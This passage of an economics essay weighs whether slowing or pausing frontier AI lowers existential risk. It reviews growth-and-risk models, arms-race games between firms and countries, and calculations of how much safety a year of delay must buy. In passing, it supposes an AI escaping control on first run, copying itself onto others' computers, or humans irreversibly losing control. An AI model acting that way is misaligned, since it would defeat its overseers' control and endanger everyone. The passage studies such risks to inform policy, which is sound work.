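Opponents of a slowdown therefore have trouble arguing from both consumption and safety. Forgone consumption matters most when γ is 1 or less, but at those values growth can't bring lasting safety in this model. A high γ lets growth bring safety but makes the extra consumption worth little in itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Chetty among their evidence for a γ above 1, although his average estimate was at most 0.97.

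They illustrate the curve with a simulation in which γ is 1.5, technology grows at 2% a year and today's hazard is 0.1% a year. In this simulation, the hazard rises for about 25 more years and then falls, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from today onwards. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same reasoning, a year in which all technology stood still would lower it by 0.065 points.

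With the simulation's numbers, the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year in the long run and takes about 170 years to halve. If technology instead improved by the same amount every year, its growth rate would keep shrinking, and the hazard would fall so slowly that a catastrophe would be certain, as it would be with no progress at all.

There is some evidence that societies put more effort into safety as they grow richer. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, points to the rising share of research spending that goes to health, the growing cost of safety and environmental rules since 1970, and the increase in research on alternative energy. But unlike medicine, which protects the people who buy it, spending to prevent extinction protects everyone, so each country has a reason to let others pay for it. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million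 on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates what the world gives up to reduce the risk, because it leaves out the consumption that regulation prevents.

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, developed the argument in 2020 with a model in which the risk of catastrophe depended on how much people produced and consumed. He found that even a short period of stagnation could greatly shorten humanity's future, but that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grew quickly with the size of the economy. According to a forum *Summary* of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers this the best argument for a temporary time of perils. But he objects that technology, rather than consumption, plausibly causes the most worrying risks.

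The newer model makes the hazard depend on technology directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it meets his objection. They still have to assume that β is larger than α, which means that the hazard would fall if people held their consumption constant and spent all further growth on safety. That may be true of pandemics, where money buys vaccines and monitoring. But we don't know whether any amount of money would let people guard against an AI more capable than they are.

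### When speed itself is dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish transition risk, the danger of creating a new technology, from state risk, the danger of living with existing technology. Transition risk includes the chance that a laboratory releases a virus during an experiment, or that a new AI escapes control the first time someone runs it. If transition risk were the only kind, stopping progress would carry no risk.

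Let the transition hazard be proportional to Ȧ^ζ, so that doubling the speed of progress multiplies the hazard by 2^ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed makes the hazard twice as high for half as long, so each advance carries the same risk however quickly people make it. If ζ is 2, the hazard is four times as high for half as long, so the total hazard doubles. The next table adds to the three-stage example a transition risk that is as large as the state risk at today's speed, so each contributes 0.25 to X.

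| Speed of progress | Chance of catastrophe from state risk alone | With transition risk, ζ = 1 | With transition risk, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped for good in the first stage | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Half of today's | 39% | 53% | 46% |
| Today's | 22% | 39% | 39% |
| Double | 12% | 31% | 46% |

If each advance carries a fixed risk, doubling the speed reduces the cumulative risk by a quarter instead of a half. If concurrent experiments make one another more dangerous, today's speed happens to be the safest. The safest speed in this second case is today's speed multiplied by the square root of the ratio of state risk to transition risk. If transition risk were four times as large as state risk, the safest speed would be half of today's.

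*Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, quotes the new version of the paper as saying that the safest growth rate remains positive "as long as there is any state risk at all". 2PM takes this as a reason for leaders never to slow down. But a positive rate can be far below the current one, as the square-root rule shows.

Safety policy can make speed less dangerous. In the version with a planner who is already paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk whenever

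ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

With β and γ both at 2, this holds for any ζ below 3, because faster development makes the planner stricter. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates the effect. In the formula, safety measures cover every experiment at once, as testing wastewater for new viruses does. If each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, running twice as many experiments requires twice as much equipment.

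### Slowing one technology

Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration* applies Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result to AI. It argues that going through ten steps in five years rather than twenty means less exposure to danger, and concludes that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". That doesn't follow, because the result is about speeding up everything that affects the risk by the same proportion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that encouraging vaccines while discouraging ways to engineer viruses may do more for safety than changing the speed of research as a whole.

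The result can reverse sharply in a variation on one of their examples. Suppose safety measures improve over time regardless of how fast the dangerous technology advances, so that the hazard in year t is 10% × A / (1 + t)², where A is the level of that technology. If A stays at 1, the cumulative risk is 0.1 and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative risk is 0.2 and the chance of surviving is 82%. If A grows in proportion to 1 + t, the cumulative risk is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. A frontier slowdown is more like holding A down while safety improves than like general stagnation, since biosecurity, ordinary research and narrow AI would all continue while the most capable systems were delayed.

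The example doesn't apply if progress in safety depends on frontier AI. Researchers may need advanced systems to develop defenses against engineered viruses, or to study how those systems fail. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) divides AI risk into the danger of operating a model and the danger of training a more capable one. A pause adds months of operating risk and only postpones the training risk, so it raises the total risk unless people use the time for safety research. The size of the increase depends on when the pause happens. In the three-stage example, ten extra years add 0.01 to X in the first stage and 0.03 in the second.

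The benefit from getting richer also comes too slowly to help much with AI. Gan uses a forecast by the AI Futures Project in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts in 18 months. Even at 10% annual growth, consumption would rise by only about 15% in that time. With a γ of 1.5, that would eventually lower the hazard by about 7%.

When Aschenbrenner posted an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, on the Effective Altruism Forum (leopold 2019), readers raised the problem of timing. One asked why his graphs covered hundreds of years when people who worry about AI expect the decisive events within 20 to 100 years. The same reader took Ord's estimate of a 19% risk from human activity over the next century, removed the risk from technologies that would never arrive if growth stopped now, and got 0.3% to 4%.

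Trammell replied that most of the risk Ord estimates comes from developments later in the century. If the current hazard is 1% a century, he guessed that stopping growth would lower it only to about 0.8%, because existing nuclear weapons and an unstable climate would remain. This is a good argument against expecting stagnation to be safe, but it also implies that waiting a year adds little risk. The increase is 0.01 percentage points at his rate and 0.1 points at the simulation's. If AI carries a 5% risk of extinction, a year's delay would make up for the added risk by removing 1/500 of the AI risk at his rate, or 1/50 at the simulation's.

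### Coordination and war

Another reader of the draft quoted Carl Shulman's objection that the model treats safety policy as a single decision by all of humanity, which he called "assuming away approximately all of the problem". In his view, a world that made decisions this way would have no nuclear arsenals, since nobody would pay to build weapons to use on themselves. It would have contained Covid-19 at the start, and fear of falling behind wouldn't lead any company or country to take risks with AI. Shulman argued that real countries fear conquest however rich they are, so growth alone doesn't make them stop taking such risks.

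When asked whether spending on safety might do much more good than growth because each country neglects it, Aschenbrenner replied that this "could definitely be the case". But he added that safety spending might help only for a while, whereas even one year of slightly faster growth leaves people permanently richer and so willing to pay more for safety.

In the 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy can reduce or overturn their result. They think a slowdown would lower cumulative risk only if the policy failure were "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefit of reaching stricter safety policy sooner. They also deny that the paper argues against regulating risky technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation forward. The paper is therefore an awkward source for people who oppose both a slowdown and regulation.

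Shulman's examples suggest that severe and lasting policy failures are normal. The countries with the largest nuclear arsenals include some of the richest, and they haven't disarmed despite decades of growth.

### Clancy's estimates for biology

The models do not establish how dangerous new technology is. Clancy, then a research fellow at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used forecasts of the danger from biology to assess whether speeding up science is worthwhile. He first estimated that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He then added a "time of perils", a period in which terrorists can design viruses and which would start sooner if science sped up.

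If those viruses could kill many people but not end civilization, science would remain worthwhile as long as they raised annual mortality by less than about 0.15 percentage points. With eight billion people, that is 12 million extra deaths a year. Clancy compared this threshold with forecasts from a tournament of 170 people, half of them subject experts and half superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. Both groups expected far fewer deaths.

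Whether faster science does more good than harm depends partly on the risk of extinction. The experts' forecast of the annual risk was 140 times the superforecasters'. On the experts' forecast, in one version of the model, faster science does more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of current welfare. If that threshold rises in proportion as the risk falls, it would be around 14,000 years on the superforecasters' forecast. A continuing risk of 20% a century implies an expected future of 500 years, so faster science would do more harm than good on the experts' forecast but not on the superforecasters'. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' forecast.

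The tournament also provides weak evidence that biological danger could peak and then decline. The experts' median chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period was 1.2% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. Those medians imply an annual risk of about 0.35% between 2030 and 2050, but only 0.05% afterwards. The superforecasters' medians imply a much smaller fall, from 0.06% to 0.05%. Differences between medians give only a rough estimate of annual risk, but the experts' answers fit Clancy's suggestion that it may be worth moving quickly through the dangerous period to reach a safer one.

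Clancy didn't model AI, partly because private companies rather than universities drive its progress. AI could still change his results in either direction. Chatbots that teach laboratory skills would make bioweapons easier to build, but advanced AI might provide defenses against them. He worries that faster progress in biology could lead to an attack before AI provides a defense, and slowing AI while biology kept advancing could have the same effect. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that any separation of useful technologies from harmful ones would break down within about a decade. Clancy replies that if transformative AI is close, even a few years of separation could be valuable.

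### Races that nobody wants to win

Shulman's objection is stronger when companies compete to build the same technology. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI brings doom but slows the firm down. Dividing the same total resources among more firms makes the industry develop AGI faster and makes that AGI more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

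An invented example with five equal firms shows how this can happen. AGI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, which each firm counts as a loss of 100. Otherwise the winner gains 100 and the others gain nothing. Each firm in the race has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4, so all five would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that quits alone gives up its chance of winning and still faces the danger from the other four, so its expected payoff is −20 if the risk stays at 20%.

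A firm would benefit from quitting alone only if that lowered the risk by more than 16 percentage points, from 20% to below 4%. For a firm that counts extinction as a loss of 1,000, a fall of 1.6 points would be enough. But if quitting doesn't change the risk, the firm should stay in the race however much it fears extinction. An agreement that stopped all five firms would leave each better off, which may be why the heads of competing AI companies ask for common limits while their companies keep racing.

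Governments can face the same incentives. Tan's *The Suicide Region* explains why the United States and China are speeding up, even though investors usually do best to wait when a project's value is very uncertain. It models a game in which each country fears that the other will move first. *Against racing to AGI* disputes that racing is in a country's own interest, arguing that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the benefits to the winner and neglect the alternatives. In the example with five firms, reducing the prize from 100 to 10 also lowers the necessary fall in risk to 1.6 points. Whether a country should slow down alone therefore depends on how much it would really gain from winning and how much safer its restraint would make the world.

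Policy can change these incentives, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the right policy depends on the market. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments by firms, and a cautious public developer can each help under some conditions. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A cap on computing power could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

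The leading country can slow down alone for a limited time without losing its lead. The AI Futures Project, whose figures Gan uses, puts that lead at four to eight months and estimates that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. After that, the rival would decide how carefully to proceed. Because the rival's systems would still arrive, a long delay by the leader alone would forgo much less growth, and reduce risk much less, than a delay the rival joined.

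## How much risk reduction a year of delay must buy

A slowdown postpones AI rather than ruling it out, so we need to know how much safer AI must become during the delay to justify it. Jones uses his second model only to compare adopting AI now with never adopting it, but we can use the same equations to calculate this. The new calculation below keeps his assumptions that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, that the effective discount rate r is 2%, and that AI raises growth from 2% to 10%. It also assumes that humanity finds out at the start whether it survives, so a delay changes the probability of a catastrophe but not its date.

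### The price of one year

With log utility, the steps are as follows.

1. If people adopt AI now and survive, total discounted utility is 6/0.02 + 0.10/0.02², or 550. Without AI it is 350, so AI adds 200.
2. A one-year delay leaves the logarithm of consumption 0.08 lower in every later year, and the gap builds up during the first year. The discounted loss is (0.08/0.02²) × (1 − e^(−0.02)), or 3.96.
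3. Survivors therefore get 546.04 instead of 550.
4. If p is the risk without the delay and p′ the risk with it, the two options are equally good when (1 − p′) × 546.04 = (1 − p) × 550.

The probability of survival must therefore rise by a factor of 550/546.04, or 0.73%. If the risk starts at 10%, it has to fall by 0.65 percentage points.

For any γ of 1 or more, a delay of D years costs survivors this share of their utility:

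s = cutoff × (1 − e^(−kD)), where k = r + (γ − 1)g₀.

Here g₀ is growth without AI, and the cutoff is the highest risk worth accepting if the alternative is never having AI. The bracket is the share of AI's benefit lost to the delay. To make up for the loss, the probability of survival must rise by s/(1 − s).

If γ is 2, the cutoff is 4.9% and a one-year delay loses 3.9% of AI's benefit, so the required rise is 0.19%. If γ is 3, the cutoff is 1.9% and the delay loses 5.8% of the benefit, so the required rise is 0.11%. The delay loses a larger share of the benefit when γ is higher because more of AI's value then comes early, before ordinary growth has made people rich. The required rise still falls because the benefit itself is so much smaller.

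| Rise in survival probability needed to justify the delay | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, with the assumptions above | 0.73% | 0.19% | 0.11% |
| Ten years | 7.1% | 1.6% | 0.85% |
| One year, 3.5% growth with AI | 0.19% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| One year, 30% growth with AI | 1.3% | 0.25% | 0.14% |
| One year, discount rate of 4% | 0.93% | 0.33% | 0.20% |
| One year, discount rate of 1% | 0.50% | 0.10% | 0.06% |
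| One year, AI also halves the death rate | 1.1% | 0.65% | 0.58% |

Even with log utility, a more patient planner would wait longer to reduce the risk from AI, although they would also accept more risk if the only alternative were a permanent ban. As the discount rate falls from 4% to 1%, the maximum acceptable risk roughly doubles, but the share of AI's benefit lost to a one-year delay falls from 3.9% to 1.0%, because a patient planner cares more about the many years after the delay.

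If γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate more than triples the price of a year's delay.

These required risk reductions are higher than the one part in a billion that follows from Bostrom's 2003 argument, because Jones's planner discounts the future. They are lower than the 1.8 percentage points that the earlier VSL comparison implied for log utility and 10% growth. That comparison valued survival at today's living standards and left out later generations.

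If AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, a one-year delay has to remove 72% of that risk to be worth the lost growth with log utility, 19% if γ is 2, and 11% if γ is 3. A delay can't remove more risk than there is, so someone who has log utility and thinks the risk is very small can reasonably oppose even a short delay.

The calculation overstates the required risk reduction in one way. A real delay would postpone the danger along with the growth, so everyone would get at least one more year of life. If the risk is 10%, accounting for this lowers the required reduction from 0.65 to 0.55 percentage points with log utility. If γ is 2, the requirement drops from 0.17 points to almost exactly zero, so the extra year of life makes up for the lost growth even if nobody makes AI any safer.

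### Houlden's pauses

In Houlden's model, a pause can make AI safer, and the danger recurs every year the AI runs. He first considers a six-month pause before people start using an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% annual hazard. The economy grows at 2% in the meantime, and the pause lowers the hazard to either 0.95% or 0.9%.

In his results, the pause raises welfare only if marginal utility falls slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. At best, it adds 3.27% to the discounted value of the future. In other cases, it lowers that value by around 0.4%.

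This result differs from the table, where a low γ makes a delay harder to justify, because Houlden's planner can limit the danger by switching the AI off. Under Jones's original stopping rule, a planner with log utility would run this AI for 80 years, while one with a γ of 2 would run it for only five. Lowering the hazard by a tenth removes 0.08 of cumulative hazard in the first case and 0.005 in the second. The planner with the higher γ gains little from a safer AI because they run it so briefly. If most of the danger comes at the transition, switching the AI off later would not avoid it.

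Houlden also works out the best length for a pause if the hazard falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In his original results, a pause was best only if safety improved quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low, but it could then be long. He mentions pauses of five and 13 years, which would lower the annual hazard from 1% to 0.6% and 0.27%, respectively.

In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind these results. The code had found local optima, pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not necessarily the best overall. In some settings, the corrected code gives an optimal pause longer than zero. Houlden left the original table in the post, so a zero in that table is poor evidence against pausing.

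### Waiting to find out

So far, the assumption has been that a delay makes AI safer by a known amount. A delay may also give people time to learn whether AI is dangerous. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

Suppose there is a 3% chance that an AI would kill everyone and a 97% chance that it is safe. A year of tests would detect a lethal system with probability q, in which case people would never launch it. If γ is 2, launching now has an expected utility of 0.97 × 341.7, or 331.4. Waiting has an expected utility of

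0.97 × 341.0 + 0.03 × q × 325.

The first term covers a safe AI that arrives a year late, and the second covers a lethal one that the tests catch. Waiting is better if the tests would catch more than 6.5% of lethal systems, or more than 37% with log utility. The tests don't make any system safer in this example, so they help only because people can still decide not to launch.

This option is valuable because people can end a delay at any time but can't undo extinction. Jones cites *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), in which Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman find that delaying a technology with large benefits and large costs can be best if the costs are partly irreversible.

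If people learn about a technology mainly by using it, they learn little during a complete halt. They could instead adopt it gradually, starting with uses whose harms are reversible. For example, a company can withdraw a faulty translation system, but it may be unable to recover an AI that has copied itself onto other people's computers.

Faster potential growth can also be a reason to adopt AI more slowly, if the danger grows along with the benefits. Suppose an AI that brings 10% growth carries a 2% risk of extinction, and a more powerful one that brings 30% growth carries a 6% risk. If γ is 2, delaying the first AI by a year is worthwhile if it removes at least 9% of the risk. For the second, removing 4% is enough. With log utility, the thresholds are 36% and 21%. The more powerful AI is three times as dangerous, but the rise in survival probability needed to justify a year's delay is less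 than twice as large. A higher growth forecast therefore strengthens the argument against delay only if this required rise grows by a larger proportion than the risk.

### What a year of safety research might achieve

Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the risk. Gan asks what a regulator could promise without knowing this, if it wants to limit both the monthly hazard and the delay. No stage of development may come more than 12 months late, because a rival could then catch up.

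Gan takes his main numbers from the same 18-month AI Futures Project forecast as before, and stresses that they are judgements. At full speed, the chance that humans irreversibly lose control during those 18 months is 75%. Computing power doubles every six months.

The monthly hazard is the danger of operating the current model plus the danger of training a stronger one, multiplied by e^(−S), where S is the stock of safety knowledge. At full speed, companies spend 5% of their computing power on safety research, and each month of this research lowers the hazard in every later month by 8.3%. Gan chose that figure to match the AI Futures Project's guess that strict regulation would cut the total risk to 40%.

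Operating the final model without any safety knowledge would be 57 times as dangerous as the regulator's limit allows, so researchers have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. Even if they get all the computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, or 17.2 months in total. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can fulfill both promises.

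One plan works if research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes. Companies spend the first year entirely on safety, then follow the original development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the same path uses an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. At that productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. But customers get no AI services until month 30, so they lose 13% of the value of five years of services. A frontier slowdown would be less drastic because it wouldn't cut customers off.

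A milder plan leaves customers' share of computing power unchanged and moves only capability research into safety for the first year. It would still exceed the monthly limit near the end, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, which more than triples the chance of avoiding one. If we count losing control as extinction, Jones's model requires that chance to rise by only 0.73%, even with log utility.

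The pause would still be worthwhile under much less favorable assumptions. Suppose the risk at full speed is 10% and safety research is only a twentieth as productive as Gan assumes. By a rough calculation with his formulas, the pause would still lower the risk by nearly one percentage point, more than the 0.65 points needed to justify it under log utility. Someone who accepts the 10% estimate but opposes the pause has to argue that safety research achieves almost nothing in a year, or that the pause would fail for political reasons.

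### If safety research needs frontier models

Research on today's models may not help much with later ones. Gan's formula for the net benefit of pausing for a month is

safety knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still.

If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results stay useful, the best time for a 12-month pause is at the start, when the most hazard is still ahead and the current model is not yet very dangerous. If research instead becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what people learn at the start no longer applies to the final model, the best time to begin is month 9.2. Pausing then leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% if the pause begins immediately.

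In the extreme case, researchers learn nothing useful until they have a stronger model. A year's pause at the start would then raise the risk by less than one percentage point, and the economy would lose a year of AI growth. Bostrom's advice to develop the system quickly and pause before deploying it makes the most sense in this case.

Waiting for a better model to study is also dangerous, because three-quarters of the hazard in the scenario comes in the last three months, and a late pause can't undo a catastrophe that has already happened. If research stays as productive as it was at the start, and safety research keeps its usual share of computing power during the pause, a pause that starts at month 15.9 or later makes things worse. By then the model is so dangerous to operate that running it for longer adds more risk than the research removes.

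Slowing development without pausing it can increase the risk if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, cutting capability research to 7.7% of computing power would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because companies would operate each dangerous model for longer. Requiring companies to use older models for their research would raise it by 16.8 points, because that rule slows development most at the end.

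### Pausing with a rival

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a second country to the scenario. That country starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. About 81% of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, so it slows as it gets closer and has less to copy.

If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%, and a joint pause lowers it to 27%. On these numbers, the leader could get nearly all the benefit of the first year without an agreement. After that it would lose its lead, so a longer pause would require the rival to join.

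A joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7%, one of 36 months to 2.3%, and one of 48 months to 1.5%. The second year raises the probability of avoiding catastrophe by 27% and the third by 5%, both far more than is needed to justify the lost growth in Jones's model. The fourth raises it by only 0.8%, barely above the 0.7% needed with log utility. If γ is 2, the fourth year needs to raise it by only 0.17%, so it is clearly worthwhile.

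All these figures assume that the first country to reach the final level of AI ends the danger from both programs. If the rival's program continues to completion instead, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. The figures also assume that the productivity of safety research is constant, so they don't cover the case where that productivity depends on stronger models.

A long agreement may also be hard to keep. Computing power continues to grow during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed development could catch up faster. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. The other country therefore has to detect cheating sooner, which requires more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to it.

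In Gan's main example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it means they would never agree. If both countries commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the agreement can last until month 25.5. Gan chose the countries' payoffs for illustration, and the dates are sensitive to them. When he replaces the milder risks in the example with those from the scenario, the countries can sustain an agreement only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would stay paused even if the rival cheated, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter the rival.
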